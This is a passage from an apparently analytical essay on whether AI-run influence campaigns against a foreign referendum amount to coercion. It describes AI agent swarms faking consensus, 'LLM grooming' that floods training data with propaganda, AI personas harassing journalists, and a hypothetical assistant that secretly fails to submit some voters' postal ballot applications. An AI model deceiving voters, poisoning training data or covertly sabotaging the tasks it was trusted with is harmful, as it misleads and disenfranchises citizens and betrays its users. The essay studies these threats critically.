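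Parfit's example of the fishermen suggests a way that many small acts could together come closer to coercion. Each fisherman on a large lake catches as much as he can, which barely reduces anyone else's catch. Because they all do it, the stock collapses and they can no longer feed their families. The small effects add up to the loss of an option. If AI campaigns have effects like this, a large enough campaign could take an option away from voters or from State B.

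### Reach and simulated consensus

Scale can help a campaign reach more people, simulate a consensus, crowd out other sources, and make people depend on one adviser.

An honest agent that reaches more voters gains influence but does not become coercive, because the last voter to hear from it has the same options as the first. A campaign can also reach people it never contacts directly. In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues cite an estimate that 36 percent of people in the region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide. This limits how many people AI agents can talk to directly. But those online include many journalists, politicians, teachers and religious leaders, who pass on what they read through radio and conversation. Listeners may never learn where a story came from, and an online fact-check may not reach them.

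A simulated consensus gives a voter apparent evidence that many people agree, which a single message can't do. In their 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues describe how a swarm of AI agents could produce one. The agents join communities that normally disagree, such as a farmers' group and a student forum. They introduce the same idea in each community's own language and like each other's posts. Members of both groups then believe that a majority on all sides shares the idea, and many adjust their opinions to match. The researchers say this may happen, depending on how platforms are designed and what they reward.

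Fake agreement is misleading because real agreement is often good evidence. Suppose each of nine neighbours has a 60 percent chance of judging a factual question correctly. If they make up their minds independently, the majority will be right about 73 percent of the time. If the nine neighbours are really accounts run by one operator, a voter has only one opinion to rely on, and the operator may not be trying to be right.

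This deception is powerful, but it leaves the voter's options unchanged. She can vote for the alliance even if she thinks everyone else is against it. The effect on State B could be more direct if officials were deceived too. Schroeder and colleagues warn in their paper on Africa that policymakers and election monitors who gauge public opinion from social media may mistake invented agreement for the national mood. If State B's ministers cancelled the referendum because they thought support had collapsed, State A would have changed the decision without changing any votes. But the decision would still have been the ministers' own, and they could have checked public support by commissioning an opinion poll.

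### Crowding out and dependence

Crowding out is the effect most like overfishing. One more fake news site makes no difference to a voter who wants to read the terms of the alliance, but a hundred thousand could make the real text very hard to find. Schroeder and colleagues describe in *Science* how cheap AI-generated posts could fill feeds until people struggle to find human conversation.

Operators can also try to fill the training data of language models with their own material, which researchers call "LLM grooming". The pro-Kremlin Pravda network copies articles across hundreds of web domains. These sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, so they seem to be aimed mainly at the software that collects text for AI companies. If a model is trained on enough of this material, it may repeat the network's stories to people who have never visited the sites.

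A swarm can drive speakers out of public life as well as hide them. Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of personas could send a journalist or politician personalized abuse and adapt it to the replies. The abuse might look like spontaneous public anger, and the target might quit before anyone worked out what was happening. If the messages contain threats, State A coerces the target directly. Nobody has threatened the voters, but they lose someone they might have listened to.

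Crowding out would take control from State B if the government and the campaigns could no longer inform voters. Jamming every radio and television station before the vote would do this in a country that relied on them. A flood of posts doesn't do this if people can still watch the public broadcaster or read a leaflet from the election commission. Platforms also have a commercial reason to limit the flood, since users who can't find anything worth reading may leave. Voters are therefore more likely to lose all information about a narrow question, such as a last-minute change to polling stations, than about the whole alliance debate. Officials could measure the damage by asking a random sample of voters to look up the polling date and the terms of membership, and counting how many succeed.

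When voters depend on one adviser, whoever controls that adviser has power over them even before exercising it. Pettit would call this domination. Chen and colleagues warn that as people come to treat AI systems as authorities on politics, malicious actors who gain control of these systems could use them for mass persuasion. Suppose seven million voters in State B ask the same assistant about the referendum. If State A secretly controlled the assistant, it wouldn't have to approach voters, because they would start the conversations themselves.

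Slanted answers from this assistant would still be influence or deception rather than coercion, since voters could read a newspaper instead. Some might find it hard to do without the assistant, but inconvenience alone doesn't leave them without an acceptable alternative. The assistant could do much more if it also carried out tasks for them. For example, it might handle postal vote applications and fail to send those from supporters of the alliance. This would take away their votes just as a locked polling station would. It would also give State A control over part of the referendum without the assistant persuading anyone.

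### Could the other side restore the balance?

One reply to the aggregation argument is that State A won't be the only side with AI agents. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) expects everyone involved in elections and referendums to use such tools soon, which would make access broadly equal. An entire operation could run on one laptop, so the alliance's supporters could afford to run one too. If their agents also changed 20,000 minds, the two campaigns would cancel out.

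Equal tools may not have equal effects, though. Olejnik thinks the outcome will depend on how each side uses them, and AI may well decide close contests. Schroeder and colleagues give two reasons in *Science* to expect the worse side to have an advantage. Social media often rewards outrage and fear more than civil argument, and an honest campaign won't use deception or impersonation. Both reasons are more convincing for public posts than for private conversations. When British researchers told a model to make things up, it wasn't significantly more persuasive. A false identity might still help an agent start a conversation the voter would otherwise refuse.

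An experiment could test the reply by randomly assigning people to talk to agents for No, agents for the alliance, both or neither. If those who talked to both ended up with roughly the same opinions as those who talked to neither, the two sides would have balanced each other. The researchers would then let one side lie or use false identities, and later give the other side the same advantage. If the dishonest agents won each time, the reply would fail, because better arguments could not explain both results. It would also fail if evidence from a real campaign showed that most people contacted by one side never heard from the other.

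Even a perfect balance of influence would address only the worry about persuasion. If State A and the alliance's supporters both threaten voters, the totals might be equal, but twice as many people would have reason to be afraid.

### Are the voters still the authors of the result?

Another reply is that State B hasn't lost control, because its own voters made the decision after listening to the agents and thinking about what they heard. This is a good answer to the aggregation argument when the agents are honest, but it is less convincing when they deceive people, because a voter can then make a decision that she would reject if she knew what State A had done.

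In *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, Pham, Rubel and Castro argue that someone can even manipulate a group without seriously affecting any member's autonomy. Their main example is the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago, where voting largely followed ethnic lines. A protest movement called "Do So!" had begun when a pensioner, Percy Villafana, crossed his arms and refused to let the prime minister walk across his property. Cambridge Analytica secretly amplified the movement, partly through graffiti that appeared to come from young people, and encouraged the young not to vote.

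The message went to young people of every background, but the firm expected young Afro-Caribbeans to stay at home and young Indo-Caribbeans to obey their parents and vote. Its client was the party that most Indo-Caribbeans supported. Alexander Nix, the firm's chief executive, told potential clients that this had swung the election by about 6 percent, but a sales pitch is poor evidence of the effect. Nix later denied that the firm had ever suppressed votes and said the campaign was a protest against corruption.

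Pham and colleagues call this "stochastic manipulation". The manipulator contacts many people, expects to change the behaviour of only a few, and doesn't care who they are. A young man who stayed at home might look back and stand by his decision, but Pham and colleagues say young voters as a group could not, because the campaign ignored their shared interest in voting.

The example is a strong reason to look beyond individual voters, but it doesn't establish coercion. Pham and colleagues themselves conclude that such campaigns weaken an election's legitimacy. Ordinary campaigns, including those that encourage people to vote, also contact many people to change a few. "Do So!" differed in that the firm hid its role and the reason for its message. That concealment would be objectionable even if the election hadn't been close.

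The reply that the decision is still the voters' own would be defeated by evidence that the messages worked equally well regardless of their content, or that voters would take back their decision once they knew the truth. The first finding would also give Tsagourias a strong case for calling the campaign intervention. To test the second, researchers could tell one random sample of voters after the referendum what State A had done, tell another about an honest domestic campaign, and ask both whether they would vote the same way again. The second group is necessary because some people regret their vote for other reasons.

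This method could reveal a deception that had misled a large part of the electorate, but it would be of little use in a very close vote. If the alliance lost by 10,000 votes, slightly more than 5,000 people changing back to Yes would reverse the result, or about one in 400 of the people the agents talked to. Researchers would probably have to question hundreds of thousands of voters to detect such a small difference reliably. State B would therefore find it hardest to prove that voters had disowned the result when the vote was close, which is also when a small campaign could have decided it.
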